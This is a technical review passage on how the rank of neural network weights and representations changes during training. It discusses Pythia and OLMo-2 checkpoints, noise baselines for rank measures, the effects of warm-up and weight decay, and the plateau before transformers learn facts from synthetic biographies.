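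*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) examined public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The singular values of a feedforward matrix in layer 7 grew at unequal rates, which is part of the predicted pattern, but the spectrum contracted with longer training. This contraction doesn't fit the prediction, because a fully learned mode in a factorized memory keeps its strength under the squared loss.

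### Rank in the vectors a model computes

Some researchers measure the rank of a model's internal vectors, called representations, rather than its weights. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied public checkpoints of the Pythia and OLMo-2 model families. They ran many texts through each checkpoint, collected the last token's vector from each text, and computed the effective rank of the vectors' covariance matrix.

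The effective rank collapsed while the learning rate was rising, then expanded by a factor of two to three, and later contracted. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, further expansions and contractions followed. The loss fell almost steadily throughout, so these changes in rank did not coincide with separate drops in loss.

The phases corresponded to changes in what the models could do. During the expansion, their predictions came to match the statistics of short word sequences in the training data more closely. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, improved mainly during the contraction. The expansion fits the idea that models add weaker patterns over time, but nothing in a simple factorized memory explains the later contraction.

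Strong directions also did not carry most of the useful information. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model correctly answered 97.0% of the multiple-choice science questions in SciQ. Removing the ten strongest directions from its representations lowered accuracy only to 96.6%, while keeping only those ten lowered it to 15.5%.

This evidence bears only indirectly on rank growth in weight matrices. A representation depends on the input and on every layer before it, so its rank can change without a similar change in any one matrix. Li, Agrawal and colleagues reproduced the phases in small models and attributed them to a combination of cross-entropy training, unequal word frequencies and a representation much narrower than the vocabulary.

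### How much of the change is noise

Measuring the change in weights removes the random initial weights, but random batches still add noise to the change. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) counts the singular values that exceed 1% of the largest one. By this measure, the update from fine-tuning a language model had 97% of full rank, while the difference between two random initializations of the same model, which contains nothing learned, had 99.6%. A report that an update is "nearly full-rank" is therefore not very informative without such a comparison.

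The threshold matters in the same way in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), which measured weight changes in small models that had learned algorithms. About half of the directions in each matrix held 90% of the squared Frobenius norm of the change, and about 80% held 99%. The singular values showed no sharp gap between strong and weak directions. For comparison, in a square matrix of pure noise, about 51% of the directions hold 90% of the squared norm and 77% hold 99%.

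A noise-like spectrum can still contain what the model learned. Cutting every matrix in the main body of the model to rank 50 kept about 88% of the squared norm but left accuracy at chance. Accuracy began to recover only at around rank 80 to 100. This is direct evidence against the simple picture in which a few strong directions account for most of the model's accuracy. The result covers only the end of training, so it doesn't show the order in which the directions appeared.

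The number of directions in an update need not match the number of facts learned. In *Behemoth* (2026), which uses entirely synthetic data, fine-tuning a model of width 256 to change one fact produced an update with fewer than 40 directions at a 95% threshold. Ten edits required many more directions, but restricting the fine-tuning to certain layers sometimes cut the rank by a factor of ten. The rank of an update therefore depends on which layers are trained as well as on how much the model has to learn. Because fine-tuning starts from a trained model, these results don't test how rank grows from small weights.

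A better test would look at updates between consecutive checkpoints. If one direction emerged during an interval, the update should have one singular value well above the noise. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) uses rank measures on such updates to compare ordinary pretraining with low-rank methods, not to look for individual increases in rank.

### Warm-up and weight decay

Most training runs begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually, and the slow progress this causes can look like a plateau. Under gradient flow, training time is the sum of the step sizes, so if the learning rate rises linearly from zero, the first half of the warm-up steps covers only a quarter of the warm-up's training time. In the Adam experiments by Boix-Adserà and colleagues, warm-up took the first 15 epochs, out of 500 on CIFAR and 360 on ImageNet. Warm-up can explain a slow start in those runs but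 not growth that continues long afterwards. It is a more serious alternative explanation for the early collapse in OLMo-2 and Pythia, which happened during warm-up.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can lower rank by itself. If a factorized memory also pays a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\lVert P\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Q\rVert_F^2)$, a balanced mode obeys

$$\frac{ds_k}{dt} = 2s_k(\sigma_k - \lambda - s_k).$$

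With weight decay $\lambda$, modes weaker than $\lambda$ disappear and the others settle at $\sigma_k - \lambda$. For strengths 4, 2 and 1 and $s_0 = 10^{-6}$, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 increases the half-times from 1.9, 3.6 and 6.9 to 2.2, 4.7 and 13.1. Weight decay therefore lengthens the stages as well as lowering the final rank.

*Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) found that small networks trained with stronger weight decay had lower stable ranks, even when they still made many mistakes. It also found small stable ranks in the trained weights of the language models Phi-2 and GPT-J. A low final rank can therefore come from weight decay and doesn't imply that the rank grew in steps.

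The final rank is only loosely related to the loss. *Spectral Weight Decay* tests a penalty designed to concentrate the spectrum on a 257-million-parameter language model. One setting cut the mean effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised the validation loss by only 1.1%.

Weight decay also complicates measurements of the change in the weights, because it shrinks the random initial weights. The change then includes a negative multiple of those initial weights, which has full rank. *InRank* trained its small GPT-2 model using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0006 and a weight decay of 0.1. At that learning rate, 10,000 steps of weight decay would shrink the initial weights by about 45%. Boix-Adserà and colleagues used no weight decay, so neither this effect nor the penalty on rank can explain their results.

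### The plateau before a model learns facts

Language models can also show a clear plateau when they learn facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on short biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace and employer. The standard model had eight layers and 44 million non-embedding parameters. They tested it on new wordings of each biography, so it could not succeed by memorizing sentences.

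The model first learned which values each attribute can take. Its loss then plateaued at the level achievable from these general statistics without information about any individual. The model began to link people to their attributes only after this plateau. The linear attention model of Nichani and colleagues similarly learned relations before subjects.

During the plateau, before the model learned the facts, its attention to the person's name rose steadily from a low level. To test whether the time needed to develop this attention caused the delay, Zucchet and colleagues saved the attention patterns of one model at different times and imposed them on a second model as it trained from scratch. With patterns from after the plateau, the second model had no plateau. With patterns from steps 500 and 1,000, it learned more slowly than with untrained patterns, because the early patterns put attention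 on the type of attribute and too little on the name.

This fits the account of an attention head as two memories multiplied together. If the head puts almost no attention on the name, very little gradient reaches the weights that could store facts about that person. But the plateau also appeared in recurrent models without attention, so it can't depend on the key-query product alone.

Zucchet and colleagues consider two explanations for the plateau. The weights may be near a saddle, or the model may need to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which they take as support for the second.

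The theory of factorized memories predicts the same proportionality, since the memory of each of $N$ equally common facts grows at a rate proportional to $1/N$. The length of the plateau therefore can't distinguish between the explanations. The attention experiment is evidence against a purely statistical explanation, because the second model learned without delay even though it also started with no knowledge of the people. Changing the initialization scale would be a more direct test, since a smaller scale should lengthen a plateau near a saddle.

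Unequal frequencies had effects that a factorized memory would also show. When some people appeared more often than others, the plateau was shorter. Its length depended mainly on the most common people, while the speed of learning afterward depended mainly on the least common. The best results came from changing the distribution during training, which let the model leave the plateau early and still learn about everyone.

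Several of the other explanations do not fit these runs, which used no learning-rate warm-up. The plateau also persisted when the researchers varied the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and model size. But they did not use rank to define the phases. If the mechanism is the same as in linear attention with equally common subjects, many singular values should rise together when the plateau ends.
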